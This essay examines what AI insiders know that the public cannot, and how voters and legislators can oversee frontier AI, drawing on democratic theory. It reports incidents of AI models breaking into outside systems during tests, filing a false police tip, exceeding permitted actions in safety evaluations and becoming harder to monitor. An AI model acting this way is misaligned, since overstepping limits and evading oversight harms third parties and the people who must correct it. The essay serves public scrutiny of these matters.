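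It is also becoming harder to see where AI falls short. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged the newest Claude model to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind them in parts of many tasks. He wrote that these weaknesses were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or invented facts. A non-specialist can catch a chatbot miscounting the letters in a word but may not notice that a well-written analysis has missed the main point.

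Experts may misjudge the public as well. In 2024, 79 per cent of experts thought Americans interacted with AI at least several times a day, while only 27 per cent of Americans said they did. The experts may have been more accurate about spam filters and recommendations, which many people don't recognise as AI. But anyone who assumes the public encounters AI as often and as knowingly as they themselves do will probably be surprised by how people react to it.

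### Experts who are more alarmed than the public

Some experts are more frightened of AI than most of the public is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, half saw at least a 5 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought the questions promoted the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

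O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, the danger that AI will destroy humanity or do it lasting, catastrophic harm. About 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that the 3 per cent figure was the same in universities and industry, and that a larger group worried about controlling future advanced AI.

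These surveys contradict each other less than they seem to. The first measured how likely respondents thought a disaster was, and the second measured what worried them most. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. Each method also favours certain answers, because asking for the probability of extinction prompts respondents to think about it, and letting them name only one worry leaves out the rest.

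People at the top of the industry are divided as well, and some say there is reason to worry. In July 2026, some company leaders and chief scientists warned that progress might outrun anyone's ability to control AI. A few months earlier, after an attack on his home, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", Axios reported. Experts also disagree about where AI is heading. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51 per cent thought that artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was inevitable, and 24 per cent did not. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk and much less likely to worry about hype.

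Learning more about AI may therefore lead people to see both more benefits and more risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public. The scientists were also much more likely to be plainly positive (21 per cent against 4 per cent). Someone who followed AI closely for a year could become more hopeful about medicine and more afraid of losing control of AI. A survey question with only "positive" and "negative" as answers would miss most of that change.

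### How much each explanation carries

Differences in experience probably explain much of the disagreement about what AI can do now and how soon it will do more. They explain less of the disagreement about whether AI will be good for people, because someone who discovers that AI is more capable than they thought may become either more hopeful or more afraid. Lack of awareness seems to explain perhaps a tenth of that disagreement, though lack of real knowledge could explain more.

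Differences in interests, values and trust fit the evidence best. They can account for the divisions among experts and the contrast between young and rich Americans, which ignorance cannot easily explain. But nobody has measured how much of the gap they explain, and the evidence for them comes from comparing groups that differ in many ways. Experts also make mistakes, which might explain part of their optimism but not why the public is so worried.

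An experiment could separate the effects of experience and interests. Researchers could give a random sample of adults the strongest AI agents for six months, teach them to use the agents for their own work, and compare their opinions with those of a similar group that received neither the agents nor the training. If the public and the experts disagree mainly because of experience, the first group's opinions should move much closer to the experts'. If interests matter more, the first group should know much more about AI but still disagree with the experts, and those whose jobs are most at risk might be more worried than before.

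## What do people inside AI companies know that outsiders cannot find out?

Someone who used the best AI agents on sale for six months would learn a lot about what those agents can do, but nothing about the models that companies haven't released. That would matter less if outsiders could build and study equally strong models themselves, which depends on whether they have the trained people and the computers.

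### Is expertise moving into companies?

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that almost 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. By then, industry's models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities, largely because companies had far more computing power.

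Companies still build nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them (92 per cent) on their own, universities built one, and five were joint projects. Comparing this share with the earlier 96 per cent can't show that universities are catching up, because the list is hand-picked and not limited to the largest models.

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and now equals that of 17.1 million H100s, a chip that companies commonly use to train models. That figure doesn't show how much capacity universities have, but a university with 1,000 H100s would have about one 17,000th of the world total, and would have to more than triple its stock every year to keep that share.

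The newest figures suggest that more people with new AI doctorates are going into academia. According to BestHub's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, the number of people finishing AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and "all entered academia". The quoted phrase probably refers only to the increase, since it is very unlikely that every graduate went to a university. Even so, that would be a change from the years that Ahmed and colleagues studied.

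Outsiders also have more to work with than you would expect from the count of models. Many developers release "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download. One such model, OLMo 3.1 Think from a non-profit institute, does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Companies also publish some of their research, and some of their staff take their skills to jobs in governments and non-profits.

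People outside the companies do become experts on how AI models work in general. But a professor who has studied OLMo in detail still doesn't know whether a safeguard failed in an OpenAI model last week.

### What companies keep private

A company's strongest models are the clearest example. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff "heavily" used an internal model, called Model 2, for programming and other work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the best model Anthropic let any outsider use, and that the company had no plans to release it. Before August, an outsider could not have learned that Model 2 existed by reading papers on AI or testing the models on the market.

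Early results from training are private too. Outsiders can estimate how much computing a company uses to train a model, for instance from its hardware, but only the company can run the half-trained model and see what it can already do.

Companies also know about failed tests and accidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards, which the company disclosed in the same August report. The contractors could not have known from the chats alone how many others were affected.

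Even the victims of an accident may not notice it. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three other organisations' systems during security tests. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three hadn't noticed. One of the models was an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

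Insiders also know more about how much AI speeds up their companies' own research, which affects how soon much stronger models arrive. Anthropic has published its conclusions but not all of its evidence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into the company's products and systems, and that AI has made research significantly faster but, in Anthropic's view, not yet twice as fast. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that when METR reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, the company gave it details of a staff survey and unpublished results from monitoring for signs of faster research. Other readers have to trust Anthropic's summary or METR's opinion of it.

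Released models can also have hidden features. When Anthropic began selling Fable 5, it limited how much the model would help develop frontier AI, and users could not see when the limit applied. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had made the limit visible after complaints and apologised. Before that change, a researcher who used the model all day might have concluded that it was simply bad at this kind of work.

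Companies seem to be telling the public less about how they build their models. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a commentary from Fudan University. The drop may overstate the change, because an average can also fall when an index adds secretive companies or includes harder questions.

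On safety, though, Anthropic at least publishes more than it used to, including a 186-page report in August. The commentator thezvi (2026) had expected little from such reports, but wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this one contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. Most of the examples here come from Anthropic because it reported them, so a company that reports nothing would look better even though its safety might be worse.

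### What insiders told Axios

In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described a mid-career manager who uses AI to search the web and improve emails, and an Anthropic data scientist who watches AI get better every day. The column reported that the big companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance. Their warnings are therefore often about progress that is "invisible to the public and government". The column gives no source for these estimates, but they roughly match the documented cases below.

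In a November news report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe such models can be released safely. Some people want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others want to stop training new ones.

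An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson, as Mills reports their replies, denied that the stronger models exist.

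There is also public evidence that people inside AI companies can use models that outsiders can't. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven for more than 150 years. Outsiders with enough mathematical training can check the proof, but they can't try the model.

The claim about how staff feel is harder to assess. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but these companies employ thousands of people, and those who talk to reporters are probably more worried than those who don't. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Outsiders can't find out which by reading more, because neither company has published an employee survey on the question.

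### How long does the public wait?

A few documented cases allow a rough estimate of the delay.

| Case (2026) | Earliest known date inside | Date in public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra | In existence by 14 August | Released 3 September | At least 20 days |
| Anthropic's Mythos generation | Finished by 7 April | Fable 5 on sale by 10 June | About two months |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | In use by about 15 July | Disclosed 14 August, not released | At least a month |
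| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Disclosed 9 September | At least seven months |
| False tip to police | 18 July | Disclosed 9 October | 83 days |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, called it the company's most capable model so far. The public could not buy a comparable model until Fable 5, and even Fable 5 passed requests about cyberattacks to an older model. The date in the Model 2 row is the end of the period Anthropic's report covered, so staff may have started using the model much earlier.

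The public therefore seems to wait between three weeks and a few months to use a new model, and perhaps several months longer counting from the first useful training results. In a month, a legislative committee might hold one hearing, but by 2026 a company could develop a noticeably better model in that time.

These delays are probably underestimates, because most of the starting dates are the latest possible ones and the table leaves out models and accidents that no company has disclosed. The cases also can't show whether the delays are getting longer, since there is no similar set from earlier years. If companies decide never to release their best models, people will learn what those models can do only from what the companies report.

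### A false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, from the Philadelphia Police Department, asked for information about an unsolved murder. At about 11:30 pm on 18 July, Claude filled in the form and wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

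Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude not to log in anywhere, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. The police website marked Claude's false tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported, so it did not mislead an investigation.

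| Date | Event | Who knew that an AI had sent the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | Nobody |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | Anthropic |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | Anthropic and the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report | Everyone |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of the discovery, citing a local television station. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date the police heard about it.

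The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Most of it came from not looking, or not looking in the right place, rather than from secrecy. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the matter for the first 72 of the 83 days. The company then kept it from the police for nine days and from the public for eleven.

Outsiders could still find out much less than Anthropic could. Both the company and the police had a record of the tip, but only the company's record showed who had sent it. A police officer who opened the spam folder would have found a vague message from a supposed witness. Anyone could buy access to Claude Haiku 4.5, but customers could not have learned from using it what it had done in a private test in July.

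Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip as one of several cases, some involving US government websites, in which Claude submitted forms it should not have or got around restrictions. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It told the affected agencies and the White House but did not name the organisations in its report. The public knows about Philadelphia's part because the police department confirmed it.

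Outsiders who run their own tests can sometimes find such things first. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond what it was allowed to do in nine of 43 test runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out eleven weeks later. The institute could discover this because it had access to the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers don't get. (Whether outside testing of this kind can inform the public more generally is a separate question.)

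### Facts that nobody has

Much of what outsiders don't know about AI models is also unknown to insiders. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in another *Behind the Curtain* column that every frontier company now has a team dedicated to working out what its own AI is doing.

One difficulty is that there are too many records for people to read. After the July break-ins became public, Anthropic found that its first search, of about 141,000 test records, had missed some records with internet access, including the January break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million records. At one minute each, a person would need about 4,000 working years to read them, so a program picked out 9.2 million suspicious records and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further cases as serious as the four break-ins, but that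 conclusion depends on how well one AI model judges the behaviour of others.

Models may also be becoming harder to monitor. Researchers have relied on models writing out their reasoning step by step, so that a person or another program can read it and catch a bad plan. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder. OpenAI said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that this was not intentional. It disputed a press report that a new technique had made the model's thinking less transparent.

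Even insiders can't say precisely how good their own models are. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The measures that still worked gave different results. According to thezvi, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on an overall index of ability, or about a month's normal progress. But on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, a large jump from Mythos 5's 50.3.

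Staff with access to the same internal results also disagree about what those results mean. Anthropic's alignment-science lead, who works on making models behave as intended, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at over 10 per cent. Some of the people who spoke to Mills thought the control problems were fixable, and others weren't convinced. This disagreement suggests that the private facts don't settle the matter, so a legislator who obtained all the companies' files would still have to decide which insiders to believe.

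The questions below differ in whether anyone could answer them.

| Question | Could insiders answer it? | Could a well-read outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have a stronger model than it sells? | Yes | Only if the company or a source tells |
| Did any test model get onto the internet last winter? | Only if they search their records well | No |
| How much faster does AI make the company's research? | Roughly | Only from what the company publishes |
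| Would the newest model deceive its testers if it could get away with it? | No | No |

Only the answer to the first question is a secret in the ordinary sense. The answer to the second may be on the company's computers without anyone there knowing it, as the tip was for 72 days. Forcing the company to publish what it knows would not reveal such an answer unless the company also had to look for it. Nobody inside or outside the company can answer the last question until the science improves, though an insider who has watched the model for months may guess better than an outsider.

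This limits how far the companies are to blame for the public's ignorance. But the gap between their staff and the public can still do harm, because it is useful to know that nobody has an answer. If a company's tests have stopped working, its staff know they are relying on judgement, while the public may assume the tests are still informative.

### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic said it left the organisations' names out of its October report because they had asked it to and because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. Someone who knew which government website Claude had got into, and how, could try to get in the same way. The security reason no longer applies once the organisation has fixed the flaw.

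Misuse is a similar worry. A full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon in a test would partly be instructions for making one. Anthropic left passages out of its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 because it thought they would directly increase the risk of misuse. But the risk of misuse justifies withholding the method more than the result. A company can say that a safeguard failed, how often, and for how long, without explaining how to defeat it, as Anthropic did with its contractors' chats.

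The same report also left out commercially sensitive information where Anthropic judged that the public benefit did not justify the harm to its business. Rivals could use some of that information. Training methods cost a great deal to develop, and giving them away might help less careful competitors catch up, which would be bad for safety as well as for profits. But a company can cite competition to justify almost any omission, including an embarrassing one, and the company itself decides what to leave out. Anthropic asked its reviewers, some of them from outside the company, to say whether the cuts were appropriate. Ordinary readers can't judge this because they can't see what was cut.

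## How much must citizens understand to oversee AI?

If voters had to understand frontier AI before having a say in it, they would never have one, because some of the facts are private and others are unknown to everyone. Voters can know less in the chain of oversight, but everyone in it still has to judge someone who knows more than they do. Political thinkers have argued for a century about how little knowledge is enough.

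### Can the public judge complicated matters?

Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, doubted that citizens could understand public affairs well enough to manage them. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he argued that people respond to simplified pictures of a world too big for them to observe. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he went further and called the citizen who can judge every public question a false ideal. He thought that on any subject a few insiders deal with it and know it, and everyone else is an outsider. In his view, outsiders can't run things, but they can back one side against another when the insiders' arrangements break down. They have to choose by crude signs, such as which side refuses to let anyone inquire into its claims.

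The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis but drew a different conclusion. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he defined a public as the people whom others' dealings affect indirectly, but seriously enough that someone should look after their interests. These people know things the experts don't, just as the wearer of a shoe knows where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows better how to mend it. Dewey thought that experts who govern without hearing from the public come to serve their own interests. In his view, citizens don't have to do the research, but they must be able to judge what other people's findings mean for them, which requires someone to publish those findings.

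Dewey's reply works well for harms people can feel, such as losing a job to an AI system or getting a wrong decision about a benefit, but less well for frontier AI's hidden failures. When Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, nobody there felt anything. If the gravest warnings about AI are right, people might feel the harm only when it is too late to do anything about it.

The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed a similar case in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). Few citizens understood nuclear strategy, and in practice a small group of officials and specialists controlled it. Dahl called rule by a specially qualified minority "guardianship" and argued against it. Decisions about nuclear weapons require technical knowledge, but also moral judgements, such as how many civilian deaths a country may threaten to deter an attack. Physicists and strategists have no special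 training in making those judgements. Dahl also distinguished delegating a decision from giving up control of it. A patient who relies on a surgeon's advice can still refuse the operation, whereas people ruled by guardians have given up the right to refuse.

Dahl's argument applies to AI almost unchanged. An insider may be better at estimating the chance that a new model causes a disaster, but has no special standing to say how big a chance is worth taking for faster medical research. A voter who accepts an insider's estimate of 10 per cent can decide that the risk is too high without understanding machine learning. But the argument doesn't show that the public would decide well. Dahl knew that most people were badly informed about nuclear weapons, and he later proposed that panels of randomly chosen citizens study one issue at a time.

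The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks democracies give too much power to people who know too little. *Against Democracy* (2016) compares voters to a jury. If a jury ignored the evidence or couldn't follow it, enforcing its verdict would wrong the defendant. Like jurors, voters impose their decisions on people who can't escape them, so Brennan thinks those people have a right to competent voters. He defends experiments with "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable, such as giving extra votes to people who pass a test of basic political facts.

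The main reply comes from the philosopher David Estlund, who argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing more doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule, and that the people who pass the test may share biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good. Brennan answers that he is only denying incompetent people the right to rule others. He has also suggested a statistical correction in which everybody votes and takes the test, and officials estimate how the public, with its actual mix of incomes and backgrounds, would have voted if everyone had been well informed.

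With AI the bias would be large, judging by how much better richer Americans did on Pew's 2022 test. Brennan's method might correct for that, but not for the facts that companies keep private, because even the highest scorers outside the companies would not know them. If the test included those facts, the companies' employees would do best, and many of them own shares in their employers.

### Deciding well with little knowledge

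Voters may not need to pass a knowledge test if they can copy someone who would pass it. In 1988 Californians voted on five rival insurance proposals, after campaigns that cost more than $80 million, according to Lupia's slides *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma* (2004). The proposals were complicated, and party labels gave voters little help. *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia, 1994) surveyed a few hundred Los Angeles voters as they left the polls. It asked how they had voted, which proposals contained policies such as discounts for good drivers, and what position the insurance industry had taken on each proposal.

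The table compares badly informed voters with well-informed voters who also knew the industry's position. It shows the difference between the groups' votes in percentage points, recalculated from the original data. The information on sponsors comes from the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll*.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Difference if they knew the industry's position | Difference if they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
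| 100 | Trial lawyers | 0.5 | 28 |
| 101 | A state legislator and an insurance executive | 2 | 8 |
| 103 | Ralph Nader, a consumer campaigner | 0.6 | 49 |
| 104 | Insurance industry | 0 | 18 |
| 106 | Insurance industry | 2 | 35 |

Badly informed voters who knew only where the insurers stood voted almost exactly like well-informed voters. Badly informed voters who didn't know the insurers' position voted very differently. This was probably because premiums were high and rising, so voters angry with the insurers could vote against whatever the insurers wanted.

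The match is probably less perfect than it looks. Voters got credit for every wrong answer they left blank, so somebody guessing at random would have counted as well informed about half the time. If the score counts only the boxes voters ticked and penalizes wrong ones, the differences are still much smaller for those who knew the industry's position (3 to 8 points) than for those who didn't (11 to 36 points). But nobody assigned the knowledge at random, so people who knew what the insurers wanted may have differed from the others in other ways.

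Later studies found that such shortcuts help only sometimes. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins questioned 1,002 people leaving the polls in San Diego in 2008 about a ballot measure requiring utilities to get half their power from renewable sources. They asked whether people favoured much more renewable power even if it cost more, and later how they had voted on the measure. About a quarter had voted against their stated preference. Knowing the measure's details, or that the power companies opposed it, made no measurable difference to how often this happened. In *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom*, Burnett and McCubbins (2013) ran fifteen tests of endorsements on three other ballot measures and found an effect in seven, sometimes a very large one.

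In San Diego, 36 per cent of people who favoured renewable power voted against the plan, while only 12.5 per cent of people who opposed renewable power voted for it. Some who favoured renewable power may have thought the plan was badly written, but Burnett and colleagues suspect that many people vote no when a proposal confuses them. If voters did the same with a complicated proposal to regulate AI, they would be letting the companies carry on as before.

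In the model behind Lupia's slides, a voter chooses between two options after hearing from a speaker who may lie. Without outside checks, the voter should follow the speaker's advice only if the speaker is more likely than not to want the same outcome and might know something the voter doesn't. Three things can make up for doubts about the speaker's motives: a penalty for lying, a good chance that someone will check the claim, or something the speaker visibly gives up to make it. If the voter is wrong about the speaker's motives, the advice can do harm. *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (Lupia, 1991) found that without certain kinds of information, sensible voters can end up voting for the outcome they like least.

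The insurance shortcut mostly fails for AI because the industry's position is hard to interpret. Some company leaders ask for regulation, and voters can't easily tell whether they want it for safety or to hold back smaller rivals. Lupia's standard for competence, that voters choose as they would have with more information, is also hard to apply because even the best-informed people disagree about whether the next model will be safe. Other voters therefore have no single well-informed choice to copy. Shortcuts should work better on narrower questions, such as whether a company must report accidents.

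### Deciding which experts to believe

Two philosophers have set out what a layperson can check about experts without understanding the science. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), lists rival experts' arguments, qualifications, interests, biases and track records, and how many other experts agree with them. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), adds signs that an expert is dishonest or refuses to answer to other experts, such as repeating a claim after others have refuted it. She thought anyone with an ordinary education and internet access could do this checking for climate change, her main example, but it is harder to do for AI.

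Goldman thought track records were especially useful, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Most people can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but they can see whether it happens on the day predicted. AI insiders have made many such forecasts about what models will be able to do. Some of the best-known experts have been too cautious, as Karpathy was about coding agents in 2025. But nobody has a track record on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone who gives it a 10 per cent chance within ten years thinks it probably won't happen, so ten years without a catastrophe wouldn't show that they were wrong. Testing such a forecaster would require dozens of forecasts at 10 per cent, to see whether about one in ten came true. Success at forecasting how well AI writes code doesn't show that someone can forecast a catastrophe.

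An expert's interests are easier to find out but harder to interpret. The usual rule is to discount claims that benefit the speaker, such as a tobacco company's claim that its product is harmless. But some AI companies say their own product could be disastrous, which seems to go against their interests but may serve them. In Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts*, the journalist Josh Marshall points out that a regulated slowdown would roughly freeze the leading companies' advantage and let them concentrate on products that make money, just as the two biggest prepare to sell shares to the public. Warnings can also make a product sound powerful. But a company that reassures people has at least as much to gain. Since either message could be profitable, knowing who profits doesn't tell a layperson which is true. Marshall still thinks people should take the safety concerns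 seriously.

Consensus is the test that works best for climate change, but it fails most plainly for AI, because surveys of AI researchers show no agreement on how likely a catastrophe is. Researchers agree more broadly on less dramatic claims, such as that tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave. Goldman also warned against judging a view only by how many people hold it. If a hundred followers would believe their guru whatever he said, their agreement adds no support to his view. Staff at the same company see the same test results and talk to each other regularly, so agreement among a thousand of them is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand researchers who reached the same view separately. It is still some evidence, because some of the staff have seen results that nobody else has.

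The remaining test, willingness to answer critics, is probably the most useful for AI. A layperson can see whether a company publishes results that embarrass it, lets outsiders test its models, and responds to objections rather than repeating itself. This is close to what Lippmann thought outsiders could judge. But a company can answer every question it gets and still hide a great deal, because critics can't ask about a failed test they have never heard of. Judging people by their answers also favours those who are good at arguing, and an employee who won't answer may be bound by a confidentiality agreement rather than hiding something.

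Experts often talk about what an AI model "wanted" or what its "strategy" was. Marshall tries to ignore that and ask only what the program did, which any reader could do too. This won't reveal whether the expert is right, but "it submitted a form that nobody had told it to submit" is much easier to check than "it was scheming".

Together, these tests can expose someone who is dishonest or badly informed, but they can't settle a dispute between honest experts. Several of the most important disputes about AI seem to be of that kind.

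### Patrols and alarms

Legislators have the same problem as voters, but more power to address it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, contrasts two ways the US Congress can oversee government agencies. The following summary draws on Magazinnik's lecture slides *Introduction to the American Political Process* (2020).

In "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself looks for problems, whether or not anyone has complained. It reads documents, commissions studies, sends observers and holds hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that help other people notice problems and report them, then waits for those reports. It might give citizens a right to see an agency's records, let them challenge decisions in court or make it easier for them to organise.

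McCubbins and Schwartz expected members of Congress to prefer alarms, since patrols take up time and mostly find things that voters don't care about. With an alarm, other people do the watching, and a member who responds gets the credit for helping. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress was doing its duty with less time and effort, though critics had accused it of neglect. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) agrees that Congress has favoured alarms and notes that alarms make headlines, while patrols bring members few votes. The theory seems to go too far, though, because Congress also does a lot of routine monitoring without an alarm to prompt it.

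Oversight that relies on people raising the alarm works only if somebody notices the problem. A pensioner knows when an agency wrongly refuses a pension, but the victims of an AI failure may not notice it, as with most of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. For many failures, then, only company staff or outside testers with special access can raise the alarm. This approach also depends on having time to respond. If a pension office is badly run, Congress can fix the rules and pay people what they are owed, but waiting for the first alarm is a poor plan when the danger is a catastrophe that nobody can undo.

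Legislators also have to understand the alarm when it comes. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe a scholarly dispute over whether handing decisions to experts amounts to giving up control or whether oversight is enough to prevent that. As Burnett and McCubbins summarise the paper, legislators can't manage their agents if they can't accurately infer what those agents know.

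### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the company and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. He also wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

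*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a fuller account of Coxon's argument. He called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about what staff believed. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

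MPR News reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Axios counted 142 million views on X alone within about a day and a half. One person can account for several views, and a view may last only a second, so these figures don't show how many people read or understood the argument. Axios also noted that others, including Anthropic's chief executive, had given similar warnings for years. Coxon's warning came weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had broken into real computer systems. How far a warning spreads seems to depend on its tone and timing as much as on what it reveals.

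Members of Congress reacted within a day. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said AI needed guardrails. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers were to include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

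Gold (2026) reported on 10 September in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. President Trump largely brushed off the concerns about AI, according to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026).

This is roughly what McCubbins and Schwartz would have predicted. An alarm went off, and members of Congress responded quickly and in public. But much of what they proposed predated the alarm. Lieu already wanted a kill switch, and Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence and pausing the construction of data centres. Coxon usefully helped them get attention for these ideas, but he gave them little new evidence about which was best.

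Coxon does fairly well on interests, one of the tests for judging experts. *Scoop* (2026), Mills' interview with him, reports that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, after four months at the company. In Lupia's terms, that was a visible cost. He still owned OpenAI shares, but he had also criticised OpenAI. On consensus, Hubinger's agreement is evidence that at least some senior staff really had the fear, but not that the fear was correct, and the two men may have relied on the same information since they worked at the same company.

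Legislators could learn little from the alarm about what was wrong. Coxon didn't point to a particular model, a failed test or a broken promise. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners in future. A legislator who believed every word would know that people inside were frightened, but not whether to require outside tests, limit what companies do with unreleased models or stop training altogether. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent didn't help with that choice either, because it was a personal judgement and came with no way to measure whether a law had lowered the risk.

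The UK's AI Security Institute had raised a different kind of alarm in August with its report on Mythos 5. It named the model, described what the model did and gave the share of test runs in which it overstepped its limits, a figure someone could compare with the next model's. The institute was acting as a patrol, testing the model without waiting for anyone to complain. Alarms like Coxon's can persuade Congress that it needs patrols to supply these details.

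### What each group needs to know

None of these groups needs to know everything, and what they need differs a good deal.

- **Voters** need to know which harms AI is already causing, how much risk they are willing to accept and for what benefits, and where politicians and organisations they have reason to trust stand. They should also know who funds those organisations. They don't need to know how training works.
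- **Legislators** need to know whether a warning comes with evidence that someone can check, which facts only the companies have, and whether any regulator can get hold of them. They also need a rough idea of what each proposed rule would cost and what it would prevent.
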